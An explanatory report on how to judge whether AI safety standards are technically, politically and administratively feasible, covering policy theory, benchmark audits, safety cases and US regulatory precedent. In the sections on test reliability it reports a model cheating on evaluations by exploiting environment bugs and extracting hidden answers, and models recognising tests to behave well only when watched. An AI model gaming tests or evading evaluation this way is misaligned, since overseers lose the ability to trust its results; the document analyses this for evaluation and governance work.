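# Judging whether AI safety standards are technically, politically and administratively feasible

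## What a safety standard is and what makes it feasible

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement on the developer of an AI system. It has a trigger, which is the condition that brings a developer or a model under the standard, and duties that then apply. Some standards are promises companies make about their own conduct, and others are law. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

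For example, a standard might require that if a model can copy itself onto new computers and earn enough money to pay for them, its developer spend at least 5 percent of the training cost on security audits in the month before release. These two abilities are the trigger, and the audits are the duty.

The drafter of a trigger must choose between testing for the dangerous capability itself and relying on a proxy. Direct testing has to cover what a determined person with full access and a realistic budget could get the model to do. A filter that blocks dangerous answers does not eliminate the capability if someone could easily remove the filter. Because this testing can be slow and expensive, drafters may prefer a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training, the money spent or a benchmark score. A regulator can check a proxy quickly, but its reliability depends on how closely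 it has matched the danger in the past. The duties in a standard can also require a developer to do something or forbid a step, such as release, until the developer has met a condition.

An AI safety standard can fail for several reasons. There may be no known way to measure what it requires, or the measurement may have little to do with the danger. The legislature or company may never adopt it. The authority responsible for enforcing it may lack the staff. Judging a standard's feasibility means looking for these problems before adoption, while there is still time to change the design.

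### Instruments and requirements

The same trigger and duties can appear in instruments of very different force. A technical standard is a document that experts agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and following it is voluntary. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies choose to sign, often organised with help from a public authority. One example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes ways to meet duties in the Union's AI Act. A binding rule is a statute or regulation with penalties for breach.

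These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) pointed out that governments and markets often enforce standards that are voluntary on paper, such as when a treaty refers to them, a national law makes them mandatory, or a government department buys only from suppliers who comply. He also noted that market pressure does little for standards that govern fundamental research and other activity far from any sale. Much of frontier safety is in this position, since a model that is still internal to its developer has no customers to insist on a certificate. A voluntary standard for testing before release therefore has less market pressure behind it than one for a finished product.

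Requirements also differ in whether they govern outcomes, processes or disclosure. For the risk that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, an outcome requirement would forbid the release of any model that raises a novice's chance of success above a stated level. A process requirement would oblige the developer to run certain tests and have a named officer approve the results. A disclosure requirement would oblige the developer to publish which tests it ran and the results. Cihon similarly distinguishes product specifications, which cover properties such as robustness or failing safely, from process specifications, which cover how an organisation researches and deploys its systems.

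The type of requirement affects feasibility because each type calls for different proof. An outcome requirement needs someone to measure the outcome, which is very hard to do safely in the weapons case. An inspector can verify a process requirement from records, but a developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model if the steps were badly chosen. A disclosure requirement is the easiest to check at face value, but its effect depends on whether anybody reads the document, can tell whether it is true and can act on it.

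### Majone's definition

The general definition of feasibility comes from Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of public policy. In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) wrote that a proposal is feasible if it satisfies all relevant constraints. A claim that a proposal is infeasible is therefore incomplete until the speaker names the constraint it violates. Majone complained that people could usually do this for technical or economic feasibility, but used "political feasibility" loosely and confused it with political cost or political opportunity. He wanted analysts to translate every judgement of political feasibility into specific constraints, whether of political resources, of the acceptable distribution of benefits and costs, or of institutions.

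A year earlier, Majone (1974), in *The Role of Constraints in Policy Analysis*, explained the underlying idea with an analogy from algebra. Gauss proved that every polynomial equation has solutions. Ruffini and Abel asked whether a formula using only arithmetic and the extraction of roots could always find them, and for equations of the fifth degree and above it cannot. Majone thought that social problems have the same structure. No one can sensibly discuss whether a government can manage a task before specifying the acceptable means and the limits of resources, knowledge and organisational skill.

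He sorted constraints into logical, empirical and policy constraints. A logical constraint binds unconditionally. One of his examples bears directly on regulation: the "law of requisite variety" of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Suppose that a controller has *m* possible moves and faces a system with *n* possible states, and that under any single move different states lead to different outcomes. A given outcome can then arise at most once for each move, so the controller can steer at most *m* of the states to it. However well the controller plays, at least *n/m* different outcomes remain. In logarithms,

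*V*ₒ ≥ *V*ₛ − *V*ₚ,

where *V*ₛ, *V*ₚ and *V*ₒ are the variety of the system's states, of the controller's moves and of the outcomes. An authority with three possible responses to twelve kinds of model failure could not bring the results down to fewer than four kinds. It could add responses, although more powers may run into legal or organisational limits, or it could reduce the variety that it faces by standardising what it regulates. The assumption about outcomes is a strong one, though. If withdrawing a model from the market produces the same result whatever the failure was, the bound no longer holds, which may be part of the appeal of blunt duties such as a ban on release.

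Empirical constraints come from observed regularities, and new knowledge can revise them. Majone's example is the finding that those at the top of an organisation have less control over it as it grows. Policy constraints come from a prior decision or convention, as when a manager looking for savings rules out any that would reduce the service to customers. Within a given decision, all three kinds of constraint remove options. For that reason Majone considered constraints more important than objectives. If one player picks the goal and another picks the constraints, the second can leave the first almost no choice. For example, a legislature may announce an ambitious goal for AI safety while the finance ministry sets the enforcement budget and an older law on trade secrets determines what inspectors can see.

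### The textbook criteria

Majone's definition does not list the constraints, but policy analysis textbooks provide headings for identifying them, and the three criteria for AI standards come from these headings. One of these textbooks is by Carl Patton and David Sawicki. *Evaluative Criteria*, Imperial's lecture notes on its 1993 edition and on a second textbook by Weimer and Vining, gives four headings: technical feasibility, economic and financial possibility, administrative operability and political viability.

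Technical feasibility covers effectiveness, meaning whether the policy has its intended effect, and adequacy, meaning how far the available resources will go towards solving the problem. A policy can be effective and still inadequate, as when a test reliably detects one dangerous capability out of ten. Administrative operability covers the agency's legal authority, staff, expertise and money, and the commitment of the people above and below it. Political viability covers whether a policy is acceptable to those with power over it, whether it fits the community's values, and whether the people it is meant for think it meets their needs.

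The other source is the handbook by Eugene Bardach. Bardach (2012), in *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*, separates evaluative criteria, which judge whether a projected outcome is good, from practical criteria, which concern what happens to a proposal on its way through adoption and implementation. He lists four practical criteria:

- legality
- political acceptability
- robustness under administrative implementation
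- improvability, the room that a design leaves for the people who carry it out to correct it

A proposal is politically unacceptable, on his account, if it meets too much opposition, finds too little support, or both. A proposal is robust if its results remain satisfactory even when implementation goes badly, with delays, excessive costs or rules so complex that nobody is sure how to comply. Robustness can conflict with improvability, because opponents can weaken a rule through the same openness that lets experts repair it.

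The two lists differ. Bardach has no separate technical criterion. He treats whether a policy would work as part of projecting its outcomes, and his most important evaluative criterion is whether the projected outcome solves the problem to an acceptable degree. Patton and Sawicki make technical feasibility a separate criterion, which is probably better for AI because the measurement of dangerous capabilities is itself disputed. Legality is also classified differently across sources. Imperial's notes place it under politics because political action can change the law, but they place the agency's authority under administration.

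The headings give three criteria for AI standards. A standard is technically sound if someone can measure compliance and complying reduces the risk in question. It is politically acceptable if the people who must agree to adopt and keep it will do so. It is administratively workable if an identified body has the powers, staff, information and time to apply it. The economic heading mostly covers the further question of whether a standard that could work is worth its cost.

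### Constraints, costs and desirability

A constraint is a condition that a proposal must satisfy to go ahead at all, whereas a drawback is something that the proposal's benefits can outweigh. If testing a model takes an extra month and two million dollars, a large enough reduction in risk would justify that drawback. But if no law allows the testing body to obtain the model, the proposal can't go ahead, however large its expected benefits, until someone changes the law or the proposal. The two are easy to confuse in politics. Angry letters from an industry are a drawback for the minister who receives them, but the industry's opposition is a constraint only if it can deprive the bill of votes that it needs.

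Some constraints become costs when the people who set them are willing to reconsider. Bardach recommends designing a programme around an assumed budget, say $10 million for emergency preparedness, and then asking what another $5 million would add. The budget starts as a constraint and becomes a cost to compare with what it buys. Majone held that calculating an opportunity cost, meaning what one would gain by relaxing a constraint, makes sense only for policy constraints. A logical impossibility, for example, can't be removed with money. A shortage of qualified testers is harder to classify, because money does not remove it this month but might within a few years.

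A feasible standard is not necessarily desirable. *Designing Politically Feasible Solutions* distinguishes between the minimum a solution must satisfy to be adopted, the most its designers can hope to achieve, and the solution they would design if adoption were their only aim. For AI, a standard designed only to be adopted would probably require developers to publish what they already publish, so it would pass easily but change nothing. Conversely, a requirement to prove that a model can never cause serious harm might be highly desirable but impossible to meet.

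There is some dispute about whether feasibility is a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, notes that people use the word both ways, sometimes to separate the possible from the impossible and sometimes to say how likely a proposal is to succeed. In the second sense, a more feasible proposal may well lead to a worse outcome than a less feasible one. Majone's definition is of the yes-or-no kind, since a proposal either satisfies every constraint or does not. But he conceded that analysts seldom know all the constraints, so in practice a verdict of "feasible" comes with a degree of confidence.

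A harder question is whether unwillingness to do something makes it infeasible. The philosopher David Estlund, whose view Carey discusses, observed that it is easy to dance like a chicken in front of your boss, although you will almost certainly never do it. He concludes that an act is feasible for someone who would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. On this account, a developer that could run the required tests but refuses cannot claim that the standard is infeasible. Yet anyone predicting whether a voluntary standard will hold has to take the refusal into account. Carey accepts both uses because he thinks judgements of feasibility serve several purposes, including allocating blame, predicting and comparing options. Another philosopher, Nicholas Southwood, holds that their only purpose is to mark what is worth deliberating about. Carey's view fits AI standards better, because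 a legislature deciding whether to rely on voluntary commitments needs to predict whether a developer will refuse, and it can do so without excusing the refusal.

### Feasible for whom, where and when

Whether a standard is feasible depends on who is pursuing it and when. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, analyse feasibility as a relation between agents and the actions and outcomes they pursue in a particular historical setting. Aligica (2018), in *Institutional Design, Social Norms, and the Feasibility Issue*, takes up the philosopher Gerald Gaus's related point that an outcome may be feasible for an agent now, infeasible later and feasible again after that, and may be feasible for one agent while it is infeasible for another.

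Whether a standard is feasible depends partly on when it takes effect, because Majone defines a constraint as anything that affects the result of a decision and is fixed for the period of that decision. A lack of trained testers may make a duty infeasible if it starts in six months but not if it starts in five years. A standard can also become less feasible over time, for example if a test that separates dangerous from harmless models this year fails to do so for next year's models. Bardach therefore warns against a static view and advises analysts to ask what it would take to change the conditions that make a policy unacceptable.

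Jurisdiction matters because success in one place is weak evidence about another. According to Imperial, the most direct way to estimate whether a policy will work is to look at how it has worked elsewhere, provided that the contexts are similar. That condition is important. In Bardach's example, a programme that nearly solved homelessness in Philadelphia may or may not suit San Francisco, where the problem could be four or five times as large per head and the climate is mild. Likewise, the success of a testing regime in a country with a well-staffed public AI institute may be weak evidence that it would work in a country without one.

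Feasibility depends partly on who is acting, because different actors have different powers. A developer can test its own model without anyone's permission. A national authority may be able to compel access to that model, but a standards body's committee cannot. The claim that independent testing is feasible is therefore incomplete without details of who would do the testing, under which law and by what date.

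### Three questions for one proposal

A safety standard might, for example, apply to any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. The developer would have to give an outside body access to the model to test it for dangerous capabilities, and could not release the model until the tests were complete. Judging this proposal by each criterion means answering a different question.

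Technical soundness depends partly on how much the outside body's finding of no dangerous capability shows about what a determined user could get the model to do after release.

Political acceptability depends on whether the legislators needed to pass the duty will still support it once developers argue that it delays their products while foreign competitors go ahead.

Assessing administrative workability means asking which existing body could obtain the unreleased model and finish testing it, with the specialists it has, before the planned release date.

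## Tests of technical soundness

Five tests help show where a proposal is technically unsound. The requirement has to be precise enough to check. The measurement has to capture the danger (validity) and give the same result when repeated (reliability). It must still distinguish safe models from unsafe ones in two years, since rules take at least that long to revise. Finally, the required safeguard has to lower the risk. The order matters because a measurement has to be defined before anyone can repeat it.

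### Is the requirement precise enough to check?

If a rule forbids releasing any model that gives "significant help" to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, two honest inspectors could test the same model and disagree about whether it complies. To prevent that, the drafter has to specify what the novice already knows, what the novice could achieve with a search engine alone, how long the attempt lasts, whether the model's safeguards are on, and how large an improvement counts as significant.

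Published safety claims usually leave out the details needed to check them, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). A company may report that outside testers found no "uplift" above its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it almost never publishes the testing protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Readers therefore can't tell what sort of model would have failed.

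Their own proposal would have NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require reproducible evidence for safety claims. The rule would cover any paper that reports a test for certain capabilities, such as autonomous hacking or self-replication, whatever the result. An editor can check whether the rule applies by reading the paper. If the rule covered only papers that claim to have found a dangerous capability, authors could avoid it by not making the claim. They could still avoid the proposed rule by never running the test, so a law written this way would also need to require testing.

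### Does the test measure the danger?

A precise requirement can still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from real bug reports in open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug and the surrounding code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. The scoring is automatic and requires no judgement from an inspector. For about 18 months, developers reported their scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI also tracks such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

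In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the audited problems. The most common fault was that tests required details missing from the description. In one case the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

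Since the auditors chose problems that a model often failed, the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to all 500. It still amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the set. A model that failed all 82 could not have scored above 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

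Bad tests lower the scores of models that can program well, while memorised answers raise the scores of models that can't. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, because the amount of memorisation depends on what each developer trained on. A safety standard triggered by this score could therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people rank its models, but these findings are easier to believe because they count against its own earlier work. A standard that named either benchmark would have included these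 faults, and correcting them could require a formal amendment.

Even a faultless benchmark would not measure harm directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, which makes it difficult to infer real-world effects from test results. Someone drafting a standard to limit AI-assisted hacking, for example, would have to show that higher-scoring models help attackers break into more real systems.

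### Does repeating the test give the same answer?

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures capability with a "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, it published three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

The cause was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon then depends on how METR scores those attempts:

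| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

There is a reasonable argument for each treatment. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so scoring the attempt as a failure seems right. But the model may have been able to do the task honestly, in which case a failure understates its ability. Finding a security hole in a test environment is also a capability that might be worth covering in a safety standard. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, though it may seem the more neutral choice.

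Suppose a standard applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours. Two laboratories with identical records of what GPT-5.6 Sol did could disagree about whether the standard covered it if they used different scoring rules. Writing the scoring rule into the standard would remove that disagreement, but results could still vary. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also change how often a model cheats. Even under METR's usual scoring rule, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon runs from 5 to 40 hours.

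METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Experts can sensibly reach a judgement this way, but that judgement would be hard to defend as the basis for a legal finding against a developer who disputed it.

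Repeating tests independently would help expose such problems, but this is rarely possible. Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that outsiders can rerun a standard image-recognition benchmark because the data and code are public, but usually have only a prose summary for claims about weapons or systemic risk. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a good test for bioweapons capability might itself be dangerous. The researchers suggest that qualified reviewers inspect such material in confidence. Where even that is impossible, they would let authors mention a result but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

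### Will the test still work in two years?

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a hard test can become easy for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released the set of 50 research-level mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38 percent for a later model. In September 2026, 14 months after the test's release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent. Days later, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026)).

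Two things complicate this story, but neither changes it much. One is that Epoch AI corrected the benchmark along the way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 it fixed 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Even if all 19 had been impossible to solve as written, a perfect model could have scored about 62 percent on the original set, so the corrections cannot account for most of the rise. The other is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the problems that Epoch AI had held back, which is the reverse of what one would expect if access had inflated the score. (Neither that difference nor the matching one on the easier tiers was statistically significant.)

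A rule drafted in July 2025 might have imposed extra duties on any model that scored above 50 percent on Tier 4. At the time, it would have covered no models. By late 2026 it would have covered the leading models, but the test could no longer have ranked them, because a model at 98 percent and a much stronger one would score almost the same. Saturation matters less for a test meant only to clear weak models, because a low score would still be reassuring, although no frontier model would get one.

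Researchers can replace an old test with a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contains 68 open problems, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and four other models scored zero. But scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the old one, so someone would have to choose and justify a new threshold. This suggests that the standard should name the capability and leave the choice of test to a body that can change it quickly. Mathematics is not a dangerous capability, and abilities that depend on laboratory work may well advance more slowly, but a drafter would need evidence of that before relying on one test for several years.

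### Does the safeguard lower the risk?

A standard could pass all four tests so far and still accomplish nothing, because measuring a danger correctly does not reduce it. The safeguard the standard requires must also work against the people and failures that cause the harm.

Engineers in other industries rank safeguards by how likely they are to remain effective. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. Ziosi and colleagues tried to apply this ranking to AI and found that it does not fit neatly. Removing dangerous material from the training data resembles inherently safe design. Some evidence suggests that it can robustly prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but it does not work well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning"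 methods, which try to remove a capability after training, suppress it in most situations, but a determined user can often restore it with clever prompts or a little further training.

How well a safeguard performs can depend heavily on whether it is tested against typical or determined users. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would get through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and one who tried 500 times would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban an account after the tenth suspicious request. Still, if a standard required filters to block 99 percent of a fixed list of requests, developers could easily comply in full while providing very little protection. A better standard would specify how much skilled effort the safeguard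 has to withstand.

A safeguard's effect also depends on what other models are available. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that anyone can download, a safeguard on one company's product mostly changes which product the attacker uses. Developers also test many safeguards on short conversations, but Ziosi and colleagues note that some serious harms build up over months of use.

### How many clean trials show that a failure is rare

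For severe harms a standard may require that a failure be extremely rare, and elementary statistics shows how much testing this takes. Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

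(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. If an expert needs an hour to judge each result, 30,000 trials would take roughly fifteen years of full-time work. A rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't especially low for a popular product, since a million uses a day would still produce a hundred failures daily.

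The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, and AI testing can break both assumptions. A laboratory might reach 30,000 trials by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the model behaves almost identically on every repetition, the laboratory learns little more than it would from 300 trials, and the bound goes back to about 1 in 100. Attackers can break the second assumption because they search for whatever makes the safeguard fail instead of drawing requests at random from the test set.

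A harder problem arises if the model can tell when someone is testing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

The effect on the bound can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction *r* of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, and that in the rest it fails as often as it would in real use. The failure rate during testing is then (1 − *r*)*p*, so *n* clean trials show only that

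*p* < 3 / [(1 − *r*)*n*].

If the model recognises 90 percent of tests, the tester needs 300,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. Nobody knows what share the model recognises, so the tester can't calculate the right number of trials in advance. The tester would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests, such as by monitoring the model after release or examining its internal workings.

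This also makes a clean record hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that worse tendencies would also have come to light. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. A standard that rewards developers for clean test results would increase the pressure towards models that avoid detection.

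### Why AI standards use capability thresholds

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For a large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one accident with core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

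By the formula above, demonstrating such a figure by trial would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years in the air. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A fault tree extends this reasoning to the whole machine by tracing an accident back through every combination of failures that could cause it.

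A large AI model has no parts with known failure rates. A developer can put several safeguards around it, such as a filter and a monitoring system, but the same clever prompt may defeat them all, so it would be wrong to multiply their failure rates together. The risk also depends on people outside the developer's control. Suppose that *a* groups a year try to make a weapon, that the model raises each group's chance of success from *s*₀ to *s*₁, and that a success causes harm *H*. The expected harm that the model adds each year is

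*a*(*s*₁ − *s*₀)*H*.

A developer can learn something about *s*₁ from a valid capability test, and something about *s*₀ from a comparison with people who lack the model. But there is very little data on *a* or *H* because such attacks are so rare. If the number of groups doubled, the risk would double even if the model stayed the same.

Developers use capability thresholds. A company states that once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will not release the model without certain safeguards. The company then has to determine what the model can do, which is difficult, rather than how much harm it will cause, which nobody can predict. This lets the company act before anyone has been harmed. However, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision is hidden in the choice of threshold.

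Ziosi and colleagues criticise current practice on several grounds. Some companies treat a threshold as the point at which they stop a release, while others treat it as one of several levels that require progressively stronger safeguards, so outsiders cannot easily compare them. Companies often leave out the safety margins that the European Union's code of practice calls for. These margins allow for the possibility that testers missed part of a model's ability, that the model improves after testing, or that someone disables a safeguard. For example, if a threshold corresponds to a score of 60 and testing typically misses 10 points of capability, the duties attached to that threshold should begin at a measured score of 50 at the latest. Companies also tend to judge each risk separately and seldom explain how they would judge the total risk.

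Numerical limits based mostly on expert guesses can seem more precise than they are, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may end discussion too early. They also report progress, including work that broke nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and estimated how much AI assistance changes each one. Cybercrime is common enough to supply some data, so numerical limits will probably become workable there sooner than for biological weapons or loss of control. Until then, a standard that set a limit of, say, one catastrophe in 10,000 years would fail the first of the five tests because no inspector could check it.

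### What safety cases offer

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and it later spread to fields including cars and healthcare. A developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack, divide that claim into smaller ones about each stage of an attack, and attach test results to each. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step in the argument that fails.

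Safety cases are attractive for AI because they can combine evidence that no single threshold could, such as test scores, the results of attempts to break the safeguards, the way the developer trained the model and the plan for monitoring it after release. They also put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their published policies.

Safety engineers have objected to how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that most safety cases for AI come too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests only confirm this. AI safety cases mostly argue, after training, that the finished model has not shown a dangerous capability. Feakins and colleagues warn that these cases could become "paper safety", documents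 that approve decisions already made. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the practices behind the record.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case no longer shows that its writers understand the system when they work under severe time pressure and can have an AI model draft the document. They propose that whoever approves a release should also have to show that they can explain the safety argument, challenge it and predict what would happen if part of it were wrong. They tried the method on two scenarios and devised such tests, but had not yet given the tests to any decision-maker, so the method's value remains unproven.

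Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether safety cases suit AI at all. Safety cases work best for mature systems whose hazards are well known, and an argument about known hazards cannot rule out unknown ones. Developers could address the complaint about timing by starting their safety cases on the first day of training, but this objection would remain.

A duty to produce a safety case is easy to write into a standard, and it is easy to check that the safety case exists. Whether its argument is good enough is a matter of judgement, so the technical soundness of the duty depends largely on having an assessor who can find the weak step. Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed rules, because a safety case has to change as the system changes.

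### "To the extent feasible" in American law

American courts have already ruled on what makes a safety standard technically feasible. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to set, for toxic substances, the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer material harm to health, even over a full working life. The Secretary acts through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Three court decisions in 1980 and 1981 settled most of what the clause requires.

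OSHA cut the permitted concentration of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The leading opinion held that before the agency asks what is feasible, it must show that existing exposure creates a significant risk that a new standard can reduce. The agency did not need exact figures and could rely on cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them.

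In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a federal appeals court considered OSHA's limit on workplace exposure to lead. Employers argued that many plants could not meet it with existing equipment. The court replied that OSHA could require technology not yet in general use, but had to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could develop and install controls that met the limit in most of its operations. A standard was economically feasible if it did not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry, even if some individual firms would close.

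In the third case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the industry wanted the agency to prove that the benefits of its cotton dust limit justified the costs. The Supreme Court refused to require this. It took "feasible" in its ordinary sense of "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote the clause. This reading is close to Majone's definition of feasibility, since the cost of a control matters under the Act only when it is high enough to be a constraint.

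These decisions offer a workable way to divide the burden of proof, although they do not govern AI developers' duties to the public. A regulator would first have to show that current practice creates a significant risk, then that its requirement would reduce that risk, and then that a typical developer could probably comply by the deadline. It would not have to prove that every developer could comply today. Two parts of the test fit AI badly. It is unclear what a "typical firm" would be when there are only a handful of frontier developers. AI safety also lacks an equivalent to the established instrument OSHA could use to measure lead in the air, which let everyone agree on what compliance meant even while they argued about how to achieve it.

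### Standards that force new technology

A technology-forcing standard deliberately requires something that industry cannot yet do. The usual example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent a year later. No car on the market could meet these limits, and the manufacturers said they could not meet the deadline. They faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car they sold in breach of the standards.

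Technology forcing means setting a standard that existing technology cannot yet meet. It helped put catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water, in most American cars of the 1975 model year. The argument for it is that manufacturers know more than the regulator about what they could invent, and have a reason to be pessimistic in public. If a standard requires only what they say is possible, they have little incentive to discover more. A firm deadline gives them that incentive, and it creates a market for suppliers who would profit from proving the manufacturers wrong.

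The Environmental Protection Agency at first refused to delay the 1975 standards, but after an appeals court ordered it to reconsider, it postponed them by a year and set weaker interim limits. Congress added further delays, so the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits took effect only around 1980, and the nitrogen oxide limit not until the 1990s. The government also had to make large filling stations sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst. The law still produced much cleaner cars, probably sooner than a more cautious law would have.

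Several conditions helped. A laboratory could measure the emissions target in grams per mile, and Congress could set it without knowing how anyone would reach it. Honda, for example, met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no catalyst. Inventors had worked on catalysts for exhaust gases since the 1950s, so there was already a plausible way to meet the target. Missing it was also tolerable, because a car that was only 80 percent cleaner was still a large improvement.

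Some AI requirements resemble this. A standard could require that a skilled outside team with a stated budget fail to steal a model's parameters during a three-month exercise, or that a safeguard against weapons assistance withstand a thousand hours of expert attack. Developers might fail these tests today, but everyone would know what passing meant, and security engineers have many partial solutions to build on. A developer's claim that such a requirement is impossible deserves about as much trust as the carmakers' claims did in 1970.

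The reasoning does not carry over to a requirement that a model have no hidden tendency to deceive its developers. There is no measure of that tendency equivalent to grams per mile for emissions, and the obvious substitutes are unreliable when models can recognise that they are being tested. A strict deadline would then push developers to find whatever passes the test. Volkswagen did this even with a well-defined measurement, by programming diesel engines to run cleanly only in the laboratory. A model might learn during training to behave well only when tested, without anyone intending it.

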